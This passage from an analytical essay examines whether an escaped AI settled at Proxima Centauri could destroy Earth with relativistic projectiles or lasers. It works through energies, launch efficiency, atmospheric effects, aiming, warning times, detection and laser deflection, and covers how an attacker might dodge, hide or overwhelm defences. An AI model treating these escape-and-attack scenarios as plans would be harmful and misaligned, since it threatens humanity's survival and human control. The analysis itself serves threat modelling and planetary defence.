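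The last limit is that planets follow predictable orbits, which makes them the easiest targets. Millidge writes that any galaxy-wide power that noticed Earth could destroy it today, so he wants a sensible share of humanity to move into free-flying habitats as soon as possible. Wiblin thinks people could have backups on random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years. He sees little danger before then, because hostile aliens have had a billion years to attack Earth and have not done so.

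We can reasonably take comfort that aliens have not attacked Earth, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to an escaped AI, which does not exist yet and so could not have attacked already.

### Equal rivals and Earth

The anonymous review objects that assuming equal rivals makes Millidge's result circular, and that inequality is the normal case. The charge of circularity seems too harsh, because matching the two sides is a fair way to isolate the effect of distance. A large r also leaves room for the sides to be unequal.

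The value of r depends on the defender. Millidge gets a high value by giving the defender scattered habitats that keep moving, telescopes far out in space and lasers already in place. Earth has none of these, so it is a much easier target for the same weapons at the same distance. An attack that fails against habitats that can change course could hit Earth, because an attacker can calculate Earth's path.

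The difference in size is also far larger than the factor of ten that Millidge allows. An AI that collected one percent of a Sun-like star's light would have some 200 billion times the power that humanity uses now. Even on the very generous assumption that Earth could defend itself with a millionth of the attacker's power, the ratio that the review's figures imply for deflecting projectiles, it would fall short by a factor of 200,000. Humanity would need to expand its industry far beyond Earth before the comparison with Andromeda made sense.

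At first, the inequality could be reversed. A colony that has just landed at Proxima is also young, sits on a few asteroids with predictable orbits, and has no fog to hide in. If friendly AIs had used their head start to disperse industry around the Sun, they would be the prepared defender in Millidge's story, and the colony would be the naive civilisation that a first strike could destroy. So an escaped AI would probably leave the solar system alone if it were well settled and well defended, at least while other stars were unclaimed.

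If people stayed on Earth, they would use almost none of the Sun's light and leave most of the solar system unoccupied. Millidge's defence advantage belongs to whoever already occupies a place and has built industry there, so people would not have it beyond Earth. An AI could come back and take the asteroids and the sunlight without fighting the ruinous war that is supposed to deter it.

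## What a projectile or beam could do to Earth

An AI that stayed at another star could strike Earth only by sending energy, either as a moving object or as light. Textbook physics is enough to calculate how much energy an object carries and how tightly a beam can focus. The effects on Earth are less certain, especially for an object moving near the speed of light.

### Energy per tonne

In special relativity, a body of mass m has energy mc² at rest and γmc² when it moves, so its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc². At low speeds, γ − 1 is close to β²/2, which gives the ½mv² of school physics. At 0.99c, ½mv² is only about a twelfth of the true kinetic energy.

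For one tonne, mc² is 8.99 × 10^19 joules, or 21.5 gigatons of TNT, so a tonne carries 21.5 × (γ − 1) gigatons of kinetic energy. *MAD with aliens* (Korhonen 2013), a paper on whether hostile aliens would gain by attacking Earth, includes a similar table that agrees with this formula to within one percent. The last column below gives the mass needed to match the energy of a very large asteroid impact, 65 teratons (65,000 gigatons).

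| Speed | γ − 1 | Gigatons per tonne | Korhonen's figure | Tonnes for 65 teratons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.00504 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 600,000 |
| 0.5c | 0.155 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 20,000 |
| 0.9c | 1.29 | 27.8 | – | 2,300 |
| 0.99c | 6.09 | 130.8 | 130.8 | 500 |

Korhonen puts the largest bomb ever exploded at 0.05 to 0.06 gigatons of TNT and the world's nuclear stockpile at 6.5. A two-tonne projectile at 0.5c would match the stockpile's energy, as would a 50-kilogram one at 0.99c. Even a craft not built as a weapon could carry this much. Korhonen estimates that one like Daedalus, a 1970s British design for an uncrewed interstellar probe, would have about 145 gigatons of kinetic energy at 0.12c. Comparing energies somewhat overstates the damage a projectile would do, since 6.5 gigatons released in one place would do less harm than thousands of warheads spread over thousands of targets.

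### Matching the dinosaur-killer

Asteroids are a better standard. Lubin and Cohen's *Don't Forget to Look Up* (2022) studies how to stop a ten-kilometre asteroid or comet found only six months before impact. The impact would release about 65 teratons of energy (2.7 × 10^23 joules), which is 10,000 times the yield of the world's nuclear stockpile and similar to the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Other estimates for the dinosaur impact include 100 teratons, which Lubin and Cohen also quote, and 24 teratons (10^23 joules), which Kurzgesagt uses. To match these energies at 0.99c, a projectile would need a mass of between 180 and 770 tonnes. Lubin and Cohen's asteroid weighs 1.36 trillion tonnes, but a 500-tonne iron ball five metres across would carry about the same energy at that speed.

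A smaller projectile might be enough. Lubin and Cohen count any asteroid wider than about five kilometres as an existential threat, and a five-kilometre asteroid has an eighth of the energy of a ten-kilometre one with the same density and speed. A projectile of about 60 tonnes at 0.99c would match that energy. Unlike the dinosaurs, though, people can store food and dig shelters, so an AI that wanted to kill everyone would probably send several projectiles.

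An attacker that only wanted to wipe out humanity would have no reason to break Earth apart, which would take far more energy. Pulling a uniform sphere apart against its own gravity takes 3GM²/5R. For Earth, that is 2.2 × 10^32 joules, about 800 million times the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. A projectile carrying that much energy at 0.99c would need a mass of 410 billion tonnes, and a swarm collecting one percent of the Sun's light would need almost two years to power it, even with no losses.

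### The launch

The Sun gives off 65 teratons of energy in 0.7 milliseconds. One percent of Proxima's light, about 6 × 10^21 watts, would supply that much in 45 seconds. Humanity would take around 450 years to use the same amount at its present rate.

These times assume that all the energy ends up in the projectile, and no known launcher comes close to that. The best-studied method is the light sail. The most detailed plan, in Lubin's *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), is for a laser array of 50 to 70 gigawatts that would push a wafer-sized craft with a one-metre sail to 0.26c in about ten minutes, at an efficiency of around 26 percent. The craft would carry about 3 × 10^12 joules, which is less than a kiloton of TNT and some 90 billion times less than the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

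*Relativistic Spacecraft Propelled by Directed Energy* (Kulkarni, Lubin and Zhang, 2017) shows that light bouncing off a sail moving near the speed of light gives up nearly all its energy, but takes longer and longer to catch the sail. At 0.99c, the craft gains energy at only one percent of the rate the laser emits it. The rest is still in flight and will reach the sail later, provided the beam has not spread wider than the sail by then. If a perfect mirror catches the whole beam, the paper's equations give an overall efficiency of 93 percent at 0.99c.

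Real equipment is less efficient. In *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails* (2022), the efficiency of the whole system tends towards 22 percent near light speed, a limit that depends on the assumed lasers and materials. The laser's light also reaches the sail at a longer wavelength as the sail speeds up, 14 times longer at 0.99c, so either the sail must reflect different wavelengths or the laser must shift to shorter ones.

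The projectile would also need a long distance to accelerate. At a steady 1,000 metres per second squared, about 100 times Earth's gravity, a 500-tonne projectile would take 24 days to reach 0.99c and would cover 0.06 light-years. The laser would fire for only about the first three days, and its last light would reach the sail on day 24.

An AI without such a laser could use rockets. Kurzgesagt's fictional attackers fuel theirs with antimatter, which annihilates ordinary matter and releases the full mc² of both. The notes assume an exhaust speed of 0.69c and an industry that turns 0.001 percent of its power into antimatter. Under those assumptions, accelerating 2,300 tonnes to 0.9c takes about 8,700 tonnes of antimatter, whereas humans have made a few nanograms so far. Making that much would take nearly 300,000 times the energy of the impact.

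The next table compares the three cases. Its last column shows how many times an industry would have to double, starting from the three gigawatts of Armstrong's first square kilometre of collectors, before one year's output could supply the energy for a single 65-teraton shot.

| Launch method | Energy needed | Time at 1% of the Sun's output | Time at 1% of Proxima's output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
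| Perfect efficiency | 2.7 × 10^23 J | 0.07 seconds | 45 seconds | 22 |
| Laser sail, 22% | 1.2 × 10^24 J | 0.3 seconds | 3.4 minutes | 24 |
| Antimatter rocket at 0.9c | 7.8 × 10^28 J | 5.7 hours | 5 months | 40 |

Waste on this scale would delay an attack but not rule it out. The worst method would take 18 years longer than one with no waste if the industry doubled every year, or 180 years longer if it doubled every decade. All three figures are below the 50 doublings needed to reach one percent of the Sun's output, so an AI could have a planet-wrecking weapon long before it had a proper Dyson swarm.

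Kurzgesagt's attackers send 1,000 missiles, each delivering 300 kilograms at 0.999999996c with the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. At such speeds, the fuel is by far the larger part of the problem. Making the antimatter would take 84 years of one percent of their star's output. The notes give 102 days because they leave out a factor of 300, the mass of each projectile in kilograms.

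### What happens in the air

An asteroid usually reaches the ground, digs a crater and throws up rock. A relativistic projectile might not dig a crater or throw up rock, but there is little research on this. Kurzgesagt acknowledges that the weapon is mostly science fiction.

The closest thing to a simulation of a projectile strike is in *Observational Signatures of Sub-Relativistic Meteors* (Siraj and Loeb, 2020), which investigates whether exploding stars throw solid grains at Earth. It models objects with radii of one millimetre, one centimetre and ten centimetres falling through the last ten kilometres of air at 0.1c. Between 96 and nearly 100 percent of the energy went into a shock wave, and at most four percent became radiation, mainly ultraviolet. The radiated share rose with size, so a larger weapon might release more of its energy as a flash. The model assumes that air nuclei cannot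 pass right through the object, and its formula for how deep they penetrate only covers speeds up to 0.45c.

They estimate that a rocky object slows down once it has run into roughly its own mass of air. A rock with a radius of ten centimetres would reach that point 24 kilometres up, and one with a radius of two metres would reach it at ground level. The 500-tonne iron ball would meet only about 200 tonnes of air on its way down. If it stayed whole, it would hit the ground at roughly 0.94c.

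The ball would break up in the air. Every proton and neutron it met would strike it with 5.7 billion electronvolts, a thousand times the energy per particle in Siraj and Loeb's model. These collisions would produce far more heat than it takes to blow the ball apart in the 34 microseconds it needs to cross the last ten kilometres of air. The debris would spread out, meet more air and stop sooner, so it would probably release most of its energy above the ground. Kurzgesagt reaches the same conclusion by comparing its missiles to cosmic rays, which the upper air absorbs. But a cosmic ray is a single nucleus, while the nuclei in a solid ball follow each other into air that the first ones have already pushed aside. Only a detailed simulation could show how far down the ball would get.

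Slower projectiles would behave more like asteroids. At 0.1c, a 600,000-tonne rock would carry as much energy as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. It would be about 75 metres across, and the air in its path would have only a thirteenth of its mass, so much of its energy would probably reach the ground.

Unlike an asteroid, a projectile travelling faster than roughly 0.65c would also produce a burst of penetrating radiation. Above that speed, colliding nuclei have enough energy to create new particles, which decay into gamma rays, muons and neutrinos. The neutrinos would carry some of the energy away harmlessly. The blast would kill anyone close enough to receive a large dose from the rest.

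Dust might matter less if a projectile burst in the air than if an asteroid hit the ground, because the burst would dig a smaller crater and throw up less of the pulverised rock that darkens the sky. Heat would matter more. Lubin and Cohen calculate that 65 teratons would warm the atmosphere by about 55 °C on average if all of it stayed there. They give this as a reason not to let the fragments of a ten-kilometre asteroid burn up overhead, and the same reasoning applies to a projectile.

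An attacker could make this worse by splitting the projectile before it arrived. According to a 1964 American military survey that Kurzgesagt cites, a ten-gigaton bomb bursting 72 kilometres up would deliver ten calories per square centimetre, enough to start fires, out to between 130 and 520 kilometres, depending on the weather. Sixty-five teratons would make 6,500 such bursts, and even at the shorter range they would cover the whole side of Earth facing them. A relativistic fragment may turn less of its energy into light than a bomb does, so this is an upper limit on the fires.

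### Wear and aim

The space between stars contains thin gas and a little dust, and both do damage at these speeds. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The Interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated the damage to gram-sized craft moving at 0.05c to 0.5c. At 0.2c, dust wears away about half a millimetre of the front by the time the craft has passed through roughly half the gas and dust between here and Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima. A single grain 15 micrometres in radius could destroy a one-gram craft, but the chance of meeting one is negligible. Karlušić (2017), in a comment on the paper, objected that Hoang and colleagues had misapplied a model of the damage from gas atoms, which leaves open whether dust is a greater danger than gas.

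Dust that would ruin a wafer-thin spacecraft would do little damage to a five-metre iron ball. London (2018) points out in *Evaluation of the Hazard of Dust Impacts on Interstellar Spacecraft* that grains pass through thin structures with little harm but leave all their energy in thick ones, so a solid projectile would take the full force of every grain. Even so, if damage half a millimetre deep at 0.2c is scaled up by energy alone, it becomes about 30 centimetres deep at 0.99c over the whole trip from Proxima, which is less than a tenth of the ball's width. This estimate is crude, because the calculations of Hoang and colleagues stop at 0.5c and faster grains dig deeper.

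Gas would also heat the projectile's front face. An estimate of the kind Hoang and colleagues use gives a temperature of 1,350 to 1,850 kelvin at 0.99c, if that face had to radiate all the heat. Iron melts at about 1,800 kelvin, but graphite survives to roughly 4,000, so a graphite cap would be enough to protect the front.

Aiming is harder. From Proxima, Earth's radius covers an angle of 1.6 × 10^-10 radians, so a projectile crossing at 0.99c would miss if its sideways speed were wrong by more than five centimetres a second. Timing matters too, because Earth moves through its own width every seven minutes. Unless the projectile came in along the line of Earth's motion, it would have to arrive within three and a half minutes of schedule after a flight of more than four years.

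Interstellar gas and magnetic fields would also disturb a craft's flight. Hoang and Loeb (2017), in *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium*, found that gas drag would delay a one-gram craft by two hours over a 20-year flight. Earth moves 17 times its own width in two hours. The craft would pick up an electric charge, so magnetic fields would bend its path and rock it back and forth about every half hour. Heavier objects are disturbed much less. Drag would delay the 500-tonne ball by well under a second, and magnetic fields would deflect it less because charge grows roughly in proportion to an object's width, while mass grows with the cube of the width.

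No launcher is likely to set a speed of about 300,000 kilometres a second to within five centimetres a second, so the projectile would have to steer during the flight. It would need sensors with a forward view, but dust hits the front of the projectile and the metal there glows.

### Beams

Light needs no steering, but it spreads. For a round mirror of diameter d, the central spot at distance L is 2.44 × λL/d wide, where λ is the wavelength. Lubin uses the same rule for laser sails. With infrared light of one micrometre, a mirror 4.24 light-years away must be 7.7 kilometres across for the spot to match Earth's width of 12,742 kilometres. Kurzgesagt counts a narrower part of the beam as the spot, so it uses a factor of 4/π instead of 2.44 and gets four kilometres. A modest space industry might be able to build a mirror of either size.

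Handling the power is the harder problem for such a small mirror. If one percent of Proxima's output went through it, every square metre would carry 1.3 × 10^14 watts, nearly 100 billion times the intensity of sunlight on Earth. The AI would have to spread the power over many lasers whose waves stay exactly in step, called a phased array. At a million watts per square metre, the array would be 87,000 kilometres wide, seven times the width of Earth. Kurzgesagt's notes mention a chip on which engineers kept 4,096 tiny antennas in step, which is far short of what this array would need.

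If the AI managed it, the beam would do more damage than any projectile in the tables and, like Millidge's beams, would arrive without warning. One percent of Proxima's output, spread over Earth's face, would be 35,000 times as bright as sunlight. Ten minutes of it would carry enough energy to boil the oceans, if all of it went into the water. Kurzgesagt's example, a 10^24-watt beam from HD 40307, would be about three million times as bright as sunlight when averaged over half the planet, and would heat the ground to some 16,000 kelvin.

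A much weaker beam would be enough. Adding as much power as Earth receives from the Sun would take 1.7 × 10^17 watts, which is 26 doublings from three gigawatts. At the same million watts per square metre, the array would be 470 kilometres wide. If the beam were held steady for years, it would raise Earth's average temperature by something like 50 °C. Proxima is so far south in the sky that its beam would never directly hit anywhere north of about 27 degrees north. Europe and most of China and the United States would avoid direct heating, but air and water would eventually carry the heat to them.

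Focusing a beam on Earth from Andromeda is much harder. Millidge's mirrors, thousands of kilometres wide, are far too small for the patch he had in mind. He says that a telescope able to make out one kilometre in Andromeda would be about 100 astronomical units across, and the same law applies to telescopes and beams. A spot 300 kilometres in radius would therefore need an array a three-hundredth of that size, which is a third of an astronomical unit, or 50 million kilometres. That is around 10,000 times the width he allowed.

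Even with the mistake corrected, the beam would destroy Earth. A 5,000-kilometre mirror in Andromeda would spread its beam over a circle 11.5 million kilometres wide, and Earth would catch about one part in 800,000 of it. If the beam carried 10^35 watts, that fraction would be enough to pull the planet apart in half an hour, compared with 2.2 milliseconds with perfect focus.

Kurzgesagt's third weapon is a beam of electrons at 10^20 electronvolts, from an accelerator 100,000 kilometres long. Electrons repel each other, so an ordinary electron beam soon spreads, but at this energy time runs so slowly for the electrons that the beam would stay narrow for light-years. Its radiation would kill people even in deep bunkers. The notes leave out the magnetic field between the stars. In a field of three microgauss, a typical strength, these electrons would lose half their energy as radiation in about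 five days. By the time they arrived from Proxima, they would have less than one percent left, and the field would have bent them hundreds of astronomical units off course. An attacker could allow for some of the bending, but only with a very accurate map of the field along the route.

Against a planet, then, a laser looks like a better weapon than a projectile, and an AI that could launch the projectile with light would already have one. The laser needed to push 500 tonnes to 0.99c in 24 days would peak at 1.5 × 10^19 watts. Aimed at Earth, it would shine on the planet about 86 times as brightly as the Sun does.

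## How much warning there would be and whether a projectile could be stopped

A beam would reach Earth at the same moment as the first sign of it. A projectile travels slower than light, so people on Earth could in principle see it coming. A projectile launched from distance D at speed βc takes D/(βc) to arrive, while the light from its launch takes D/c. The warning time is the difference, (D/c)(1/β − 1).

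Light from Proxima takes 4.24 years to reach Earth. A projectile launched from there would give 4.2 years of warning at 0.5c, 172 days at 0.9c and 16 days at 0.99c. These figures assume that it reaches full speed instantly. A 500-tonne projectile that took 24 days to reach 0.99c would give about three more days of warning, because it would start slowly. Kurzgesagt's missiles fly at 0.999999996c, so light from their launch at HD 40307, 42 light-years away, would reach Earth five seconds before they did.

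The same formula works for a projectile first noticed in flight, where D is its distance when it gave off the light that revealed it.

| Distance when seen | At 0.1c | At 0.5c | At 0.9c | At 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.24 light-years (Proxima) | 38 years | 4.2 years | 172 days | 16 days |
| 1 light-year | 9 years | 1 year | 41 days | 3.7 days |
| 100 astronomical units | 5.2 days | 14 hours | 92 minutes | 8 minutes |
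| 10 astronomical units | 12.5 hours | 83 minutes | 9 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 astronomical unit | 75 minutes | 8 minutes | 55 seconds | 5 seconds |

An attacker could shorten the warning without using much more energy, because a faster projectile can be lighter and still hit with the same energy. A launcher without losses would use the same energy at 0.99c as at 0.9c, and the higher speed would cut the warning time by nine-tenths. At the same acceleration, though, the projectile would need almost five times the distance to reach that speed.

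### What would betray a launch

An AI that pushed its projectile with a laser would have trouble hiding the light. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) describes the usual design, in which the laser pushes on a sail and provides most of the acceleration early in the flight. Once the beam has spread wider than the sail, distant astronomers could detect the light that misses it. Lubin calculates that a modest telescope a billion light-years away could detect a laser of this kind.

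*Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails* (Guillochon and Loeb, 2026) calculates how much light would miss the sail in a peaceful case, where a 1.5-terawatt laser pushes a one-tonne craft between two planets at one Earth gravity. The laser is an array of 40-metre tiles whose light waves have to stay in step. If the tiles are typically out by a tenth of a wavelength, about 5 percent of the power misses the sail and forms a halo around it. An observer in the halo would see the star brighten for around half a minute. NASA's Roman space telescope, launched on 30 August 2026, could detect that flash from anywhere in the Galaxy. At Proxima, the flash would be more than 200 times as bright as the star. The laser for the 500-tonne projectile is ten million times as powerful and would run for about three days.

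Earth would be off-centre in the halo, because the AI has to aim at the place Earth will reach when the projectile arrives. In 16 days Earth moves about 40 million kilometres along its orbit. But with a laser this strong, even the dim outskirts of the halo should outshine Proxima. Better control of the tiles would help the AI somewhat by reducing the spill. Guillochon and Loeb put the spill at 0.08 percent if the error is a ninetieth of a wavelength, which laboratory systems can manage, but 0.08 percent of this laser's output is still 12,000 terawatts. Seeing a flash would not prove that an attack was under way, since a laser pointed at the solar system might only be carrying a message.

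A rocket would be harder to detect because its exhaust points away from the target. Centauri Dreams' *Starship Detection* (2015), an article on the physicist Al Jackson's work, explains that observers would have to be inside the narrow cone of the exhaust to see it well. Gravitational waves wouldn't reveal the projectile either. *Searching for Intelligent Life in Gravitational Wave Signals Part I* (2022) examines whether the LIGO detectors could register an accelerating spacecraft. It reports no such bursts so far, but the method works only for enormously massive craft. The waves from 500 tonnes of iron near Proxima would be at least a hundred trillion times too weak to detect.

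Astronomers could also look for the industry behind the weapon. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, includes an estimate that the James Webb Space Telescope could see lights on Proxima b, a planet of Proxima Centauri, only if they were 500 times as strong as Earth's. Waste heat is a better sign, because any industry that collects starlight has to give the energy off again as infrared radiation. If the AI used one percent of Proxima's light and its machines ran at about 300 kelvin, the star would look roughly 50 percent brighter at a wavelength of ten micrometres. But an industry with only the 1.5 × 10^19 watts needed for the launch laser would add about a tenth of a percent, which astronomers could hardly tell from the star's own flickering. The AI could therefore have its weapon before astronomers could clearly see its industry.

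### Spotting it in flight

If nobody saw the launch, the defenders would have to search the whole sky for a small object. A single known colony would narrow the search a great deal, because a projectile near light speed can barely turn and would have to come more or less straight from its launcher. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) gives the turning radius as c²(γ² − 1)/a, where a is the sideways acceleration felt on board. At 0.99c and one Earth gravity, that is 47 light-years, more than ten times the distance to Proxima.

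In Korhonen's estimate, the best-known for slow craft, sensors as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's might detect the infrared emission of a craft like Daedalus, approaching at 0.12c, at 10 to 20 astronomical units. Korhonen converts this to 12 to 24 hours of warning, but that is the craft's travel time from those distances. The light that reveals it takes 1.4 to 2.8 hours to reach Earth, so the warning would be about 10 to 20 hours. Korhonen adds that anyone who sent such a craft on purpose would probably reduce its heat signature, which would shorten the warning further.

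Hoang and Loeb (2020), in *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*, calculate how large a fast object must be for JWST to detect its heat. Gas heats the object, and within about ten astronomical units of the Sun, sunlight heats it more than the gas does. They find that at speeds of around 0.1c, the telescope could detect an object 400 metres across at 100 astronomical units, 100 metres across at ten, and half a metre across at one. A 75-metre rock at 0.1c, which would match the energy of the dinosaur-killing impact, would therefore become detectable less than 12.5 hours before it hit. The telescope would also have to be pointing at the right spot, and the calculation assumes an exposure of nearly three hours.

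A projectile moving close to the speed of light would glow from the heat of hitting gas. Hoang and colleagues calculated that at up to half the speed of light, gas atoms stop within the first few millimetres and leave all their energy there as heat. At 0.99c, by the estimate already given for the iron ball, the front could reach 1,350 to 1,850 kelvin. The projectile's motion shifts the glow to shorter wavelengths and concentrates it forward, toward the target, so observers off to the side would see little of it. In Jackson's example, a kilometre-long starship with γ = 500 gives off about 11,000 terawatts of waste heat, which its motion makes appear about 10,000 times as powerful to an observer straight ahead.

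At 0.99c, the boost multiplies apparent temperature by 14, so a front at 1,500 kelvin would look like a surface at 21,000 kelvin. Against a dark sky, JWST could then detect the five-metre ball about 1,900 astronomical units away, more than ten times as far as Voyager 1 has travelled. The warning would still be only two hours and 40 minutes, slightly less than one exposure takes. A 2,300-tonne ball with the same energy, moving at 0.9c, would be cooler and detectable from about 370 astronomical units, giving just under six hours of warning.

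However, the projectile would have the attacker's own star behind it. Korhonen notes that a projectile on a collision course hardly moves against the background. If the launcher is close to Proxima, a projectile at 0.99c would appear within about half an arcsecond of the star throughout its approach, less than a thousandth of the width of the full Moon. Proxima is about a billion times brighter than the faintest object JWST can detect, so a telescope near Earth would probably detect only the star until the last minutes.

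From a telescope one astronomical unit to the side of Earth, the same projectile at 1,900 astronomical units would appear nearly two arcminutes away from the star, and its forward glow is wide enough to reach that telescope. Several telescopes spread around the solar system could also measure its distance, which a single telescope cannot.

An attacker could make the projectile harder to see. *Colder Wars* suggests blackening the surface with soot, which would hide reflected sunlight but not heat. Making the projectile thin would work better. If the 500 tonnes formed a rod one metre wide and 81 metres long, the glowing front would have a 25th of the area, JWST could detect it from only a fifth as far away, and the warning would shrink to about half an hour. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) proposes another signature that paint could not remove, the scattering of the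 faint microwave radiation that fills space. For the five-metre ball, the scattered power would be a few hundredths of a watt, far too little to matter.

### Pushing it off course

Engineers have studied how to move asteroids with lasers. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (Lubin, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) proposes ablation, in which the laser boils material off the surface and the escaping vapour pushes the asteroid the other way. In *Orbital Simulations on Deflecting Near-Earth Objects by Directed Energy* (2016), a one-megawatt laser produces about 100 newtons of push, and a spacecraft carrying one to an asteroid 500 metres wide could deflect it in five years. With less than a few weeks' warning, no spacecraft would get there in time, so the only option is a very large laser that fires from a distance.

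Suppose the defenders have a beam weapon that fires at the speed of light, and they use it as soon as they see a projectile at distance d approaching at speed βc. The projectile kept moving while its light travelled to Earth, so it is only d(1 − β) away when they fire. The beam and the projectile close that gap at a combined (1 + β)c and meet at a distance of d(1 − β)/(1 + β) from Earth. At 0.9c, that is one-nineteenth of d.

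If defenders see a projectile one light-year out, approaching at 0.9c, their laser beam meets it 0.053 light-years (about 3,300 astronomical units) from Earth, 21 days before impact. To miss Earth, the projectile has to shift by one Earth radius in that time, which takes a sideways speed of 3.5 metres per second, about jogging pace. If they first see it one light-hour out, the beam meets it 57 million kilometres from Earth, three and a half minutes before impact, and the sideways speed needed rises to 30 kilometres per second. Vapour boiling off iron leaves at a few kilometres per second at most, so the laser would destroy the projectile long before pushing it to that speed.

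For the early case, the laser would be large but not absurdly so. Giving the eight-metre, 2,300-tonne iron ball the necessary push takes about 2 × 10^11 joules of light on the target. A mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would spread the beam over a spot 1.2 kilometres across at that distance, so the ball would catch only a tiny part of it. The iron would start to boil at a laser power of some 300 gigawatts. A one-terawatt laser, which uses about 5 percent of humanity's power, could deliver the push in 15 to 25 minutes if all of it went sideways. It would use about a billionth of the energy the AI used for the launch at 22 percent efficiency.

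A laser near Earth would hit the projectile's nose, though, so the vapour would push it mostly straight back. Slowing the projectile is much less effective than pushing it sideways. Earth takes three and a half minutes to move by its own radius, and delaying the projectile by that long would mean slowing it by about 31 kilometres per second. A sideways push needs either a lopsided nose or a laser spot small enough to heat only one side, and making a spot that small at this distance would take a mirror 300,000 kilometres wide. An attacker could also spin the projectile so that any sideways pushes cancelled out. Deflection is therefore much harder than it would seem from the figure of a few metres per second.

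### Dodging, fragments and numbers

The calculations so far assume that the projectile coasts. An AI that expected a defence would have it change course at random, and the defenders could not see the changes in time. When a beam reaches the projectile, the light used to aim it is 2d/((1 + β)c) old, which is a little over a year for the light-year sighting. The next table shows how the two problems trade off at 0.9c. Its last column gives the distance by which a beam would miss if, after giving off that light, the projectile had changed its sideways speed by only one metre per second.

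| Seen at | Time left when the beam arrives | Sideways speed needed | Miss after a dodge of 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-year | 21 days | 3.5 m/s | 33,000 km |
| 0.1 light-years | 2.1 days | 35 m/s | 3,300 km |
| 1 light-day | 84 minutes | 1.3 km/s | 91 km |
| 1 light-hour | 3.5 minutes | 30 km/s | 3.8 km |

A laser that misses by 33,000 kilometres does nothing, so the defenders would have to illuminate the whole area where the projectile might be. At one light-year, that would take more energy than the launch did. A dodge that uses less than two tonnes of propellant therefore removes the enormous advantage in the last calculation. If the defenders wait, the area shrinks but the projectile needs a larger push, so the total energy falls only in proportion to its distance. Against a projectile that dodges, they would do best to fire when it is between a tenth of a light-year and a few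 light-days away, but they would need far more power than Earth can produce.

The projectile could also steer back on course after being deflected. If its engine had an exhaust speed of three kilometres per second, cancelling a push of 3.5 metres per second would take about six tonnes of propellant, or 0.3 percent of the projectile's mass. The defenders would have to keep pushing until the propellant ran out.

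Dodging gets harder as the Lorentz factor γ grows. Reiss and Feng show that a craft can move sideways by at²/(2γ²) in time t, where a is the acceleration felt on board, because time on board runs slow. Accelerating at one Earth gravity for a year, a craft at 0.99c could move 660 astronomical units sideways, while one with γ = 10,000 could move less than 50,000 kilometres. Kurzgesagt's missiles are in the second class and could hardly dodge, but they would not need to, because Earth would have only five seconds' warning.

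The projectile's one real weakness is the forward-looking sensors it needs for steering. A laser could blind them without moving the projectile. At 0.053 light-years, a one-metre telescope blurs Earth into a patch about 600,000 kilometres across, so the projectile would probably still be refining its course when the beam arrived. An attacker might guard against this with shutters, spare sensors, or a second craft flying well to the side that sent it directions.

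Defenders could also break the projectile up, but only an early hit would give the pieces time to drift clear of Earth. If they shattered the 2,300-tonne projectile 21 days before impact and the pieces drifted apart at 100 metres per second, the pieces would spread over a circle 185,000 kilometres in radius. About one part in 840 would hit Earth. That fraction would still carry 77 gigatons of energy, 12 times the energy of the world's nuclear weapons, though it would arrive in many scattered impacts instead of one. If the projectile were shattered three and a half minutes before impact, the pieces would spread by only 21 kilometres and all of them would hit Earth.

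Reiss and Feng point out that an enemy could destroy a very fast vessel by scattering small masses in its path. A one-gram grain that hits a projectile at 0.9c releases as much energy as 28,000 tons of TNT, several times what it takes to vaporise 2,300 tonnes of iron. But the vapour would keep moving towards Earth, so the screen would have to be about 30 astronomical units out, as far as Neptune, for 99 percent of the vapour to miss. A screen as wide as Earth, with one grain for every 53 square metres, would need 2.4 million tonnes of dust. Because the line from Proxima to Earth shifts as Earth orbits the Sun, protecting Earth all year would take a ring of about 200 billion tonnes, and no natural orbit would hold it in place. A first volley could also clear a hole in the screen for a second.

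An attacker could also overwhelm the defences by launching many projectiles. Using one percent of Proxima's light, an AI could launch a thousand 65-teraton projectiles in two and a half days. If the defenders spotted them a light-year away, they would have 41 days to respond. A single laser would have less than an hour for each projectile, and the last ones it targeted would need a far stronger push than the first. The attacker could also have each projectile split into many pieces shortly before it came within the laser's reach. Korhonen assumes that no defence stops everything every time. If even one 65-teraton projectile got through, the result would be catastrophic for the planet.

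### What Earth has and lacks

No telescope is currently watching for an attack from another star. The Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the southern sky on 30 June 2026, the European telescope Euclid is in the middle of its own survey, and NASA expects the first images from Roman in early 2027. Guillochon and Loeb think these three could reveal laser launches elsewhere in the Galaxy without extra observing time, if someone searched the data for the right kind of flash. Proxima is so bright that it overloads Rubin's detectors, so watching it would require other instruments. Asteroid searches would not be a substitute, because most sky surveys discard anything that crosses the sky too fast, as Hoang and Loeb note.

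No network of distant sensors exists. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) lists the five craft that have left the solar system or are on their way out: Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons. None was built to look for incoming projectiles. *The Search for Technosignatures* describes a telescope that would use the Sun's gravity as a lens. It could map the surface of a planet around another star in squares 224 kilometres wide, enough to reveal very large structures, but it would have to operate at least 547 astronomical units from the Sun, more than three times as far as Voyager 1.

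The asteroid lasers are also only proposals, and even the one-megawatt version has never flown. Guillochon and Loeb compare launch lasers with the data centres that companies are building for AI. The Stargate programme in the United States has committed ten gigawatts, so a one-terawatt laser would need as much power as a hundred Stargates, as well as a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide in space. Korhonen also concludes, without giving figures, that reliable detection and defence would require advanced technology and a great deal of infrastructure off the planet.

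Protecting people might be easier than protecting the planet. The backup habitats Wiblin has in mind, on random orbits where distant beams would miss them, would also help against projectiles. A habitat is tiny compared with Earth and can dodge, so a projectile would have to find and follow it, and destroying thousands of habitats would take thousands of hits. Today only a handful of astronauts live off the planet, all in low orbit, and an attack on Earth would cut off their supplies.

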